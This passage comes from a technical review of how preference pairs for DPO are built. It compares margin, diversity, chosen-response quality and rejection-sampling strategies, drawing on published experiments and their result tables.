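Suppose responses A and B each have an average similarity of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 to each other. Response C is less typical, with an average similarity of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.5 to A. With $\lambda=0$, the pair (A, B) scores 1.6 and (A, C) scores 1.4, so the annotator sees two almost identical answers. With $\lambda=1$, (A, B) scores 0.7 and (A, C) scores 0.9, so the annotator compares A with C.

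Jinnai and Honda call the typicality terms "quality" because, in translation and summarisation, the output that most resembles the other samples tends to be good. It is an assumption that this also holds for open-ended questions, where the typical answer may be mediocre.

They tested AEPO by training Mistral 7B with DPO on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, and on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic HH. A reward model provided the preference labels in place of a human annotator. All methods used the same number of labels, so labelling more responses per prompt meant using fewer prompts. The table gives win rates over the SFT model, as judged by a second reward model.

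| Labelled responses | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 random responses, all prompts | 57.1% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| 4 random responses, half the prompts | 58.2% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| 8 random responses, a quarter of the prompts | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.2% |
| 2 responses chosen by AEPO, all prompts | 60.3% | 62.1% | 71.6% |

The first three rows show the same comparison between prompts and responses, this time with DPO, and the better choice depends on the task. Eight responses per prompt worked best for helpfulness and worst for harmlessness. Jinnai and Honda suggest that a model can learn to be helpful from a few very good examples, but has to see many kinds of situation to learn what to avoid. An extreme version, with 128 responses to each of one in 64 of the AlpacaFarm prompts, did worse, with a win rate of only 52.9%.

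AEPO did best on two of the three datasets. Its advantage matters mainly when labels are expensive, as they are with human annotators. Labelling all 128 responses to every AlpacaFarm prompt gave a win rate of 67.3%, but took 64 times as many labels as AEPO.

In an ablation on AlpacaFarm, setting $\lambda=0$, which ignores diversity, gave a win rate of 55.3%, lower than for random pairs. At $\lambda=0.5$, 1 and 2, the win rate was 60.3%, 60.3% and 59.8%. Jinnai and Honda take this as evidence that both diversity and quality are important. It is good evidence for the diversity term but weak evidence for typicality, because the largest $\lambda$ worked nearly as well as the others and Jinnai and Honda did not test diversity alone.

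AEPO selects two responses per prompt, so its diversity term measures difference within a pair, not variety across the dataset. Selecting for difference seems to conflict with Huang and Goyal's finding that DPO works better when the two responses are similar. However, their method also took the margin into account, whereas AEPO chooses its pairs before anyone has scored them. Two near-identical answers will probably be about equally good, so choosing different ones may help mainly by making a real gap in quality more likely.

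### Mixing public datasets

A developer can also add variety by combining datasets from different projects. *When Data is the Algorithm* describes UltraMix, a mixture drawn from TuluDPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, Code-Preference-Pairs and a dataset called ORPO. UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, yet DPO on UltraMix gave all eight models in the study a higher average score over 14 benchmarks.

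UltraMix starts with a judge model that labels every prompt for task, difficulty and quality, and a reward model that scores both responses. The recipe keeps a pair if the prompt is well written and not very easy, and the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. It then drops the pairs with the lowest-scoring chosen responses, using a much stricter cutoff for code, and removes duplicate prompts, which leaves 170,000 pairs. Finally, it adds back 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code and 3,000 on information-seeking and reasoning, to make up for pairs the filters had removed from those tasks.

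The gain could come from mixing sources or from filtering. The table shows average benchmark scores from ablations that help separate the two effects. "Reward filter" means removing pairs whose labels contradict the reward model.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| TuluDPO, reward filter only | 54.94 | 60.48 |
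| Five datasets, reward filter only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Five datasets, all steps except the reward filter | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| UltraMix | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Mixing the five datasets with only the reward filter gave results about 3 points worse than TuluDPO alone, perhaps because Code-Preference-Pairs is large and took up too much of the mixture. The reward filter, by contrast, improved every one of the five datasets for both models, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. UltraMix is also mostly TuluDPO, which supplies 81% of its pairs, and the paper describes the process as a filtering of TuluDPO.

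Filtering doesn't account for the whole gain either. Llama scored 54.16 with the 170,000-pair version, slightly below its score with reward-filtered TuluDPO. Adding the last 20,000 pairs raised Llama's score by 1.9 points and Qwen's by 1.6. This supports the idea that a dataset needs a good balance of tasks. However, the final 3,000 pairs alone account for 0.7 points of the Llama gain, which is surprisingly large for under 2% of the data. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of information-seeking prompts in TuluDPO (38.3% and 48.6%), so it is unclear how unbalanced the smaller version was. Applying the full recipe to TuluDPO alone would show whether the other four sources contribute anything.

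The benefit of variety may depend on how much preference training a model has already had. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) divides alignment into an early stage, in which the model still has to learn what people prefer, and a later one, in which it refines its best answers. Varied data helped more in the early stage. In the later stage, a varied off-policy dataset improved the model Zephyr by 3.0 points, while responses generated by a Llama model improved it by 8.6. The paper attributes the larger gain to higher quality. But Zephyr had reached the later stage by training on the varied dataset, so it may have had little left to learn from that data.

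### Many response sources and safety

UltraFeedback popularized adding variety by using more models to generate responses. Melikidze and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing their pool of 30 models while using a selection rule that favors large gaps in quality. A pool of the five largest and five smallest models worked nearly as well as all 30. The 15 smallest models also worked reasonably well, but the 15 largest did much worse. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than the size of the pool. However, the 15 largest models probably did worse because they lacked weak responses, not different ones, so the result supports the margin view at least as well.

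The strongest evidence against mixing sources comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*. They fine-tuned six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on general and safety data, then trained them with DPO on pairs built in different ways from the same 10,000 safety prompts. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a jailbreaking benchmark. GPT-4o rated how harmful each answer was from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer got a 5. The table shows the attack success rates for three of the models and the average of all six.

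| Chosen and rejected responses | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's chosen, the model's own rejected | 56% | 52% | 66% | 54% |
| A larger model's chosen, the model's own rejected | 50% | 62% | 68% | 55% |
| Best and worst from a pool of 6 models | 26% | 17% | 40% | 28% |
| Best and worst from a pool of 11 models | 30% | 5% | 39% | 22% |
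| Original human-labelled pairs | 27% | 25% | 41% | 26% |
| Best and worst of the model's own | 16% | 3% | 29% | 14% |

Pairs made only from the model's own responses gave the lowest rate for every model. Repeating the experiment with prompts from Anthropic HH led to the same conclusion. The detailed results give little support to the abstract's claim that responses from several models improve performance on general tasks. In a parallel experiment with UltraFeedback prompts, the average over five benchmarks was between 0.56 and 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.63 for Qwen 2.5 7B, whatever the source of the responses. Those benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense, which DPO may not change much.

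Wang and colleagues attribute the safety results to superficial cues. When GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the model wrote every rejected one, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. It fell slowly when the model wrote both. A linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped when the model wrote both. A model can therefore lower the loss on every pair by detecting GPT-4o's style, without learning anything about safety.

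Across all models and datasets, attack success was lowest when the pairs were moderately hard for the classifier to separate. Pairs that are too hard to separate may differ little in safety or have contradictory labels.

Wang and colleagues tried to identify the cue but could not. They used pairs in which a human-chosen response from the dataset was ranked above the model's own. In separate tests, they equalised average length, removed formatting marks, and kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. The attack success rate was 51% before these changes and 49%, 60% and 53% after them, respectively. These cues do not explain the failure, and the explanation that a cue is responsible remains plausible but unproven.

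Wrong labels are another possible cause. The models had already had safety training, so some of their own responses to harmful prompts were presumably safe refusals. Labelling all of them as rejected would teach a model to refuse less often. A reward model checked which response was better in the pools and the self-generated pairs, but the pairs in the first two rows of the table had no such check. He and colleagues' result with Tülu also supports this explanation, since always rejecting the model's own responses left it worse than before DPO, even on ordinary chat.

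The results are therefore much stronger evidence against letting the source decide the label than against using many sources. The pool of 11 models was safer on average than the pool of six, the reverse of what one would expect if variety itself made models less safe. The remaining gap between the large pool and self-generated data also depends on how one counts successful attacks. Wang and colleagues report a second measure, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals. On that measure, the pool of 11 models did as well as self-generated data for Llama 3.1 8B and better for the other five models. For Mistral 7B v0.3, 12% of attacks succeeded with the pool and 68% with self-generated data. GPT-4o's ratings are the better guide to actual harm, because an answer can be harmless without containing a standard refusal.

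## The view that the quality of the chosen response explains the gains

In several of the experiments described so far, the data that worked best also had the best chosen responses. When Song and colleagues used four candidates per prompt instead of two, supervised fine-tuning improved as much as preference training did, although it never uses the rejected response. The fourth view is that, in general, DPO mainly teaches a model what good responses look like, and that large margins and varied candidates help because they tend to improve the chosen responses.

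Suppose the quality of responses to a prompt is normally distributed. Increasing the number of candidates from two to eight raises the best one, on average, from 0.56 to 1.42 standard deviations above the mean and widens the average gap between best and worst from 1.13 to 2.85 standard deviations. Widening the gap by adding candidates therefore always raises the average quality of the chosen response too. Drawing a prompt's candidates from more varied sources has a similar effect. If this doubles the standard deviation without changing the mean, the best of eight averages 2.85 of the original standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.42.

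Pan and colleagues make the main case for this view. Their formula for the optimal DPO policy doesn't establish whether the view is correct, so their case depends on experiments that change one response at a time.

### Changing one response at a time

Pan and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. They pooled responses from the original dataset, its Tülu 3 version and several Mistral models, and scored them all with the Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B reward model. Each prompt had five responses, ranked best, high, medium, low and worst. In one series of experiments, they always used the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. In the other, they always used the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one.

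If the gains depended only on the gap between the chosen and rejected scores, raising the chosen score by one point would have the same effect as lowering the rejected score by one point. Changing the rejected response would have no effect if only the quality of the chosen response mattered.

| Chosen and rejected | Mean chosen score | Mean gap | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | 12.7% |
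| Best and high | −0.93 | 2.29 | 33.6% |
| Best and medium | −0.93 | 3.25 | 34.2% |
| Best and low | −0.93 | 3.97 | 34.5% |
| Best and worst | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5% |
| High and worst | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9% |
| Medium and worst | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7% |
| Low and worst | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8% |

Lowering the rejected score by 5.3 points increased the win rate by 2.9 points, while raising the chosen score by 4.0 points increased the win rate by 10.7. The win rate therefore rose about 0.5 points for each point taken off the rejected score and 2.7 for each point added to the chosen score. Pairs of the best and high responses, whose score gap was less than half as wide, also beat pairs of the high and worst responses.

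Pan and colleagues report no consistent trend as the rejected response gets worse. That is true of their smaller dataset, 4,603 prompts from the volunteer-written Open Assistant 2, where the win rate stayed between 19.2% and 20.9% in no clear order. On UltraFeedback, however, the win rate rose each time the rejected response got worse, as did scores on MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and IFEval (a test of following precise instructions). The quality of the rejected response had a small effect on that dataset.

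### Separating the gap from chosen quality

Improving the chosen response while keeping the rejected one the same also widens the gap between them. Pan and colleagues therefore built six more datasets from UltraFeedback. Two of them pair the chosen responses from another dataset with different rejected ones.

| Dataset | Mean chosen score | Mean gap | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
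| High quality, large gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| Same chosen responses, smaller gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| Low quality, large gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| High quality, small gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| Same chosen responses, larger gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| Low quality, small gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

When the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses was kept similar, better chosen responses added 8.7 points if the gap was large and 7.1 if it was small. With identical chosen responses, a wider gap added only 1.4 and 0.8 points. Pan and colleagues also report gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points from a wider gap at "constant" chosen quality, but the chosen scores in those comparisons differ by 0.6 and 1.4 points, so the gains mix the effects of the gap and of chosen quality.

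With the gap fixed, the rejected responses improve along with the chosen ones, here by 2 to 3 points. Their improvement is unlikely to explain the gain, because better rejected responses slightly lowered the win rate in the first series.

The two experiments together provide 13 UltraFeedback datasets. Whenever one dataset has a higher mean chosen score than another, it also has a higher win rate. Win rate correlates at 0.96 with the mean chosen score and at 0.43 with the mean gap. The datasets share many responses, so these are not 13 independent tests, but within this pool the quality of the chosen responses is clearly the better predictor.

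### Limits of the experiments

Every dataset in these experiments has a clear average gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chosen response should win 79% of the time at the smallest gap, 1.34 points, and 91% of the time when the best response is paired with the high one. The main argument for large margins is that they prevent wrong labels, and most of that benefit comes from moving away from a 50% chance of a wrong label. The experiments show that widening an already clear gap adds little, but not what happens when the average gap is close to zero.

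Pan and colleagues also use a single reward model to define quality. They defend this choice with a comparison on 10,000 prompts where the reward model and a language-model judge ranked the responses differently. Training on the reward model's choices gave better results. But the reward model may still favor the same style as the AlpacaEval judge, which would exaggerate the effect of the chosen response's quality on the win rate. On MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K, better chosen responses at a similar gap added 0.7 to 3.1 points, while a wider gap with identical chosen responses changed scores by −0.3 to +0.9. The quality of the chosen response still mattered more than the gap on these tests, but the effects were much smaller than on AlpacaEval.

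He and colleagues, using a different judge, also found that higher absolute scores helped when the distribution of gaps was held fixed. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to one judge. However, they trained the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so neither study shows how the effect depends on the model being trained.

Absolute reward scores are also hard to compare across prompts. Only score differences matter in the Bradley-Terry model, so each prompt's scores contain an arbitrary constant. This isn't a problem when two datasets share the same prompts. The best Open Assistant 2 responses averaged −3.00, almost the same as the −2.98 of the high-quality UltraFeedback set, but the highest win rate was 20.9% with Open Assistant 2 and 33.0% with UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback had about nine times as many prompts, which could also explain much of this difference.

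Pan and colleagues did not balance the sources of responses across quality levels. Stronger models probably wrote more of the best responses, so part of the gain may come from a particular model's style.

### Weak chosen responses can still help

Pan and colleagues argue that DPO is unlikely to produce a model whose responses are much better than the chosen ones. Geng and colleagues, who proposed the delta learning hypothesis, provide a counterexample with the same Tülu model. On AlpacaEval 2, Tülu scored 12.2 before DPO and 36.1 after training on pairs with a chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and a rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Qwen 2.5 3B itself scores 17.8. The score of 36.1 is close to the best in Pan and colleagues' experiments. It is also above the 32.8 from Tülu 3's original preference data, although GPT-4o had rated the chosen responses in that data higher, at 4.44 out of 5 on average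 against 3.98 for the 3B model's.

The optimal-policy formula allows this, because a small $\beta$ can carry the policy beyond the chosen responses.

Geng and colleagues also tested chosen responses exactly at the student's level. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts, then trained it to prefer its own answers to those of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Supervised fine-tuning on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with reversed labels lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but it can't come from imitating better answers, since the model wrote all the chosen responses itself.

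Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematical reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B on pairs with s1-7B's response as the preferred one and s1-3B's as the rejected one, without checking any answers. This worked about as well as training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. By contrast, supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions improved Nemotron-8B, while fine-tuning on s1-7B's made it worse.

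*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* compares DPO with supervised fine-tuning on two 8B students. Fine-tuning used only responses from Qwen3 4B, and DPO paired these, as the chosen responses, with rejected ones from a 1.7B model. The students scored between 2 and 10.5 points higher with DPO. Supervised fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on whether the responses are better than the student's own, while DPO can improve a student with weaker ones.

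Chosen quality can still matter in weak data. With chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, whose benchmark average was 11.4 points below Tülu's, Tülu gained only 2.1 points on average. That is about a third of its gain with the 3B model's responses, and less than would be expected from the gap alone.

### Rejected responses that differ in more than quality

Models can still learn different amounts from rejected responses of similar quality. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (*Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, 2026) tested this by keeping the prompts and chosen responses fixed and changing only the model that wrote the rejected ones. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 students with 7 to 72 billion parameters on GPT-4o's solutions to programming problems, then applied DPO on 24,248 further problems. The chosen responses were GPT-4o solutions that passed the tests, and the rejected responses each failed at least one.

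Rejected responses from smaller models always worked better than those from the student itself or from the original model of the same size. The 14B student was trained with a mix of rejected solutions from Llama 1B and the original 14B model. As the share from Llama 1B rose from 0% to 100%, the student's success rate on new problems rose from 59.73% to 63.28%.

Smaller models may make worse mistakes, so this result alone could reflect a wider quality gap. A further experiment by Cai and colleagues makes that explanation less plausible. They drew eight wrong solutions per problem from one model and selected either those with relatively high probability under the reference model or those with low probability. They kept only problems for which the selected solutions passed the same fraction of tests and had similar lengths. With solutions from a 1.5B model, the unlikely ones gave a success rate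 of 63.14% and the likely ones 61.88%. The likelihood of a rejected response can therefore matter even when quality, as measured by tests, is equal.

Some of the benefit came from rejecting real code, even when it answered the wrong problem. Rejecting random text of the same length helped the three larger students little more than supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses did. Rejecting real code written for other problems did better at every student size, by up to 1.28 points.

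These results count against the broad claim that rejected responses hardly matter, but they are compatible with the narrower finding that once a rejected response is clearly worse than the chosen one, making it even worse adds little. Cai and colleagues also kept the quality of the chosen responses fixed, so these results don't compare its effect with that of the rejected responses.

*Olmo 3* also supports paying attention to the rejected response. Its developers deliberately lowered the quality of rejected responses in their judge-labelled data, and the resulting pairs clearly outperformed the preference data from OLMo 2. But the comparison replaced one dataset with another, so it doesn't isolate the effect of lowering the quality of rejected responses.

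### Pairs with tied scores

Pang and colleagues tested the effect of absolute quality when both responses in a pair have the same rating. They selected 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with high ratings and 2,000 with low ratings, then trained two models on each set with DPO. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the length-controlled rate first and the raw rate second.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
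|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 3.7% / 10.2% | 2.4% / 1.2% |
| Both responses rated high | 2.7% / 6.3% | 4.2% / 2.4% |
| Both responses rated low | 2.9% / 7.6% | 3.3% / 1.9% |

Pang and colleagues conclude that absolute quality has a slight positive effect, much weaker than the effect of the score difference. The results don't clearly support even a slight effect, since the low-rated pairs did marginally better for Llama. Standard errors for raw win rates in this range are about 0.5 to 1 point, so the differences between high-rated and low-rated pairs could be noise.

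The result is consistent with Pan and colleagues, who also say that DPO learns little when chosen and rejected responses have nearly the same distribution. If the scores are tied, the label contains no information about quality as the scorer measures it. Anything good that both responses share also tends to cancel in the DPO update. The test therefore suggests that high quality is not enough without a quality gap between the responses, but it can't show how much chosen quality matters once there is a gap.

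The test is also very short, since one pass through 2,000 pairs takes about 16 updates at the batch size of 128 that Pang and colleagues list for their main experiments. The high-rated and low-rated ties also come from different pairs and probably different prompts, which may vary in difficulty.

Another of their experiments shows that a response labeled "chosen" isn't always worth imitating. Supervised fine-tuning on all of UltraFeedback's chosen responses lowered Llama's length-controlled win rate from 3.7% to 0.3%, while Mistral's rose slightly to 2.9%. Pan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on the best of five responses from a larger pool worked nearly as well as a form of online DPO. The two studies used different models and settings, but the contrast fits the idea that imitation requires responses better than the model's own.

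### A threshold account

A threshold could reconcile much of this evidence. Pan and colleagues suggest that once the two responses differ enough, making the rejected one worse brings limited returns. As a rough formula, if $c$ is chosen quality, $g$ is the gap and $g_0$ is the gap needed for a clear signal, then

$$\text{gain}\approx h(c)\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{g}{g_0}\right)$$

where $h$ increases with chosen quality. When the gap is zero, there is no gain however good the responses are, as in the tied-score test. When the gap exceeds $g_0$, only chosen quality matters, which is close to what Pan and colleagues found. Since gaps of 1.3 to 1.9 points already gave most of the benefit in their experiments, $g_0$ would probably be lower than that on their reward model's scale.

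Geng and colleagues report almost the reverse. In their experiments, the quality of the chosen response matters mainly until it reaches the student's own level, and beyond that the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses matters more, until its effect levels off too. The two accounts are compatible if gains level off as either the chosen quality or the gap increases. That would mean that the gaps in Pan and colleagues' data were mostly large enough already, and that many of Geng and colleagues' datasets had chosen responses that were already good enough.

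The accounts still differ on how far improving the chosen response continues to help. In Pan and colleagues' data, replacing the high response with the best one added 5.6 points to the win rate, with no sign of levelling off. Pan and colleagues give no score for Tülu's own responses, so it is unclear whether the high responses were above or below its level. The benchmarks may also explain some of the difference. Most of the 11 in Geng and colleagues' average have checkable answers, and chosen quality had smaller effects on such tests in Pan and colleagues' study too.

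A threshold on the gap is therefore plausible, but the quality of the chosen responses is not a ceiling, because Tülu scored 36.1 after learning from a model that scores 17.8. The formula also leaves out harm from very wide gaps, from pairs in which both responses are much stronger than the student's, and from labels that reveal which model wrote each response. When Curci and colleagues trained six models on pairs that always preferred Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-0.6B, three got worse and the others stayed level or gained much less than from the original multi-model data.

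### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would vary chosen quality and the gap independently on the same prompts. For each prompt, researchers could collect a large pool of responses from several models, including the student, and score them with two independent reward models. They could then build a dataset for each combination of three levels of chosen quality (below, equal to and above the student's average for that prompt) and four gaps (zero, small, moderate and large). Measuring quality relative to the student's average on each prompt would remove the arbitrary constant in the reward scores.

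The 12 datasets would need equal numbers of pairs and a similar mix of response sources. Each source would have to appear equally often as chosen and rejected, so that models could not use style to predict the label. Researchers would also need to repeat the training with several student models and random seeds, and test the results on both conversation scored by a judge and tasks with checkable answers.

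If only the gap matters, the three levels of chosen quality should give the same results at any given gap. If the threshold account is right, gains should rise sharply between a zero and a small gap and then level off, at a higher point for better chosen responses. The most informative comparison would be between a dataset with chosen responses well above the student's level and a small but clear gap, and one with chosen responses at the student's level and a large gap. If Pan and colleagues are right, the first dataset should do better. If Geng and colleagues are right, the second should do at least as well.

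## What rejection sampling and online DPO change

The closest evidence on these questions comes from two common ways of making preference data. Rejection sampling changes how many responses a developer draws and which two form the pair. Online DPO changes when the responses are generated and which version of the model generates them.

### Why more samples cannot identify a cause

If the rewards of one model's responses to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the expected distances of the best and worst responses from the mean, in units of $s$, depend only on how many responses the developer draws.

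| Samples per prompt | Best response, above the mean | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16$s$ | 2.33$s$ |
| 16 | 1.77$s$ | 3.53$s$ |
| 100 | 2.51$s$ | 5.02$s$ |
| 200 | 2.75$s$ | 5.49$s$ |

Going from 5 samples to 100 therefore raises the chosen response by 1.35$s$ and widens the margin by 2.69$s$. The candidates also become more varied. If 1% of the model's answers take some unusual approach, that approach appears at least once in 5% of batches of five and 63% of batches of 100. Because chosen quality, margin and candidate variety all rise together, an improvement from extra samples could come from any of them. To separate their effects, a researcher has to draw many samples and then select the chosen and rejected responses separately.

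### Choosing pairs by their position in the reward distribution

*Finding the Sweet Spot* does this with UltraFeedback prompts and the reward model ArmoRM. It first tests the usual rule of pairing the best response with the worst. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Beyond 20 samples, the model got worse even though the margins were larger and the chosen responses scored higher, which neither the margin view nor the chosen-quality view predicts in its simplest form.

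The main experiment uses 200 samples per prompt and four starting models. For each prompt, it selects seven responses by reward: the lowest, the highest, and those nearest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. These form 21 possible pairs, so training all four models on each kind of pair takes 84 runs. In most cases, the best results came from preferring the response near $\mu+2\sigma$ to the one near $\mu-2\sigma$. This pairing gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best and worst of five responses.

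A smaller experiment with 400 samples shows the pattern in more detail. The model's win rate before training was 23.8%.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest of 400 | Chosen: nearest to $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest to $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.4% | – |
| Nearest to $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Nearest to $\mu$ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Nearest to $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Nearest to $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
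| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% | 39.4% |

The chosen response is the same throughout each column, so differences within a column come from the rejected response. In the first column, moving the rejected response from just below the chosen one down to the mean added 20 points, and moving it further, to $\mu-2\sigma$, added only about one more. This strongly supports a threshold on the gap between the two responses. The threshold may also explain why Pan and colleagues found that the rejected response had little effect, since their smallest average gap could already have been past it.

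The table gives less support to the idea that chosen quality dominates. If rewards are normally distributed, the highest of 400 responses lies about 3 standard deviations above the mean. Pairing it with the response at $\mu+\sigma$ then gives about the same gap as pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu$. Both responses in the first pair are better, yet that pair did worse, at 42.3% against 46.8%. The pair with better responses also did worse at gaps of about 1, 3 and 4 standard deviations, though at 3 the difference was only 0.2 points. It did better only at a gap of about 5, by 49.1% to 39.4%, where the other pair used the lowest response as the rejected one, which worked badly in both columns. These comparisons are rough because real rewards may have a short upper tail, which would put the highest response less than 3 standard deviations above the mean.

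The very highest scores may also help little, because picking the top response of 400 partly selects for responses that the reward model overestimated. If half the variance in scores is error, a response that scores 3 standard deviations above the mean is on average only 1.5 of those standard deviations above it in true quality. Pan and colleagues drew their best responses from a pool that included responses from other models. In such a pool, a higher score more often means a response that the student could not easily have written.

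### Why the lowest response is a poor one to reject

Among 200 normally distributed rewards, only about four or five fall below $\mu-2\sigma$. When the chosen response was the one with the highest reward, rejecting one of those few instead of the response at $\mu-2\sigma$ lowered the win rate from 48.1% to 43.1%, although it widens the reward gap only modestly.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* explains this as saturation. The reward gap between the best and worst responses grows with the number of samples, so the log-sigmoid of that gap approaches its limit and the learning signal shrinks. But the DPO loss contains the implicit margin, not the reward gap, so the explanation holds only if the implicit margins quickly come to follow the reward gaps.

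A simpler possibility is that the lowest-scoring response is often broken in some obvious way, such as being repetitive or cut off, so the model can separate the pair without learning anything finer about quality. This would fit the training curves, where pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. The paper does not describe these responses, so this is a guess. The low $\beta$ of 0.01 used for this model may also contribute, since Deng and colleagues saw large-margin pairs produce chaotic text at the same setting.

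In a further test, positions at $\mu-3\sigma$ and $\mu-4\sigma$ were about as bad as the minimum. This result adds little, because the expected minimum of 200 normal rewards is only 2.75 standard deviations below the mean, so the response nearest to $\mu-4\sigma$ will usually be the minimum.

The paper's practical rule is to use the worst of five random samples as the rejected response and the best of all $n$ samples as the chosen one. The worst of five lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, closer to $\mu-\sigma$ than to the intended $\mu-2\sigma$, but the table suggests that either works. With this rule, performance generally rose as $n$ increased from 5 to 200 for all four models, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly after 100. The rejected response no longer gets worse as $n$ grows, so the improvement must come from the higher quality of the chosen responses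 or from the wider gap this creates.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. In the paper's own run, pairing the best and worst of five samples scored 45.2%, but the paper also cites a score of 48.2% from Meng and colleagues for the same model and pairing rule. The 49.1% reached with 400 samples is 3.9 points above the first score and 0.9 points above the second.

### Rejecting the worst or a random response

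In *RS-DPO*, an earlier paper, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) varied the rejected response in a simpler way. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Open Assistant conversations and drew 16 responses per prompt from it. They always chose the highest-scoring response and rejected either the lowest-scoring one or a random one of the other 15. If rewards are normally distributed, the average gap between the chosen and rejected responses is 3.5 standard deviations when the lowest is rejected and 1.9 when a random one is. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on the best response alone.

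The table shows results for prompts from Anthropic HH and from WebGPT, a set of questions with long answers. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10. The AlpacaEval figures come from 300 questions in the original version of the test and are not corrected for length.

| Training | HH, MT-Bench | HH, AlpacaEval | WebGPT, MT-Bench | WebGPT, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.12 | 60.2% | 5.12 | 60.2% |
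| Supervised, best response | 4.84 | 60.2% | 5.15 | 68.2% |
| DPO, best over random | 5.07 | 70.0% | 5.04 | 69.9% |
| DPO, best over worst | 5.34 | 72.5% | 5.24 | 69.2% |

Pan and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that the two rules perform similarly. That is a fair reading of the AlpacaEval results, where the rules differ by 2.5 and −0.7 points and each win rate has a standard error of about 2.6. But on MT-Bench, rejecting a random response left the model slightly below its starting score on both datasets, while rejecting the worst response raised its score. MT-Bench has only 80 questions and Khaki and colleagues give no standard errors for it, so this is weak evidence that the gap matters, though it doesn't support the claim that the rules perform similarly.

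On the HH prompts, supervised training on the best of 16 responses brought no improvement, whereas DPO with the same chosen responses added 10 to 12 points on AlpacaEval, so the rejected responses evidently helped. On WebGPT, supervised training achieved almost as much as DPO.

The method that gives *RS-DPO* its name keeps every pair of responses whose gap passes a threshold:

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i-r_j}{\tau}\right)>\eta$$

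With $\tau=1$ and $\eta=0.85$, the gap has to exceed 1.73 points. This gave 32,640 pairs from 10,300 HH prompts, and the model trained on them scored 5.49 on MT-Bench and 74.2% on AlpacaEval. In many of these pairs, the chosen response is not the prompt's best. When Khaki and colleagues kept only as many pairs as there were prompts, the method still did better on MT-Bench than pairing best with worst. A clear gap therefore seems to be enough, at least within one model's responses. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.80 raised AlpacaEval to 79.7% on HH but reduced it from 74.9% to 67.6% on WebGPT with the same reward model.

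### Online DPO with fixed chosen responses

Pan and colleagues analyse a simplified version of online DPO in which the chosen responses are fixed, perhaps written by people or a stronger model, and each rejected response is newly sampled from the current model. They prove that this is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

The main step is short. While implicit margins are small, the weight $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ is close to 1/2 for every pair, so the gradient is approximately

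$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\approx-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

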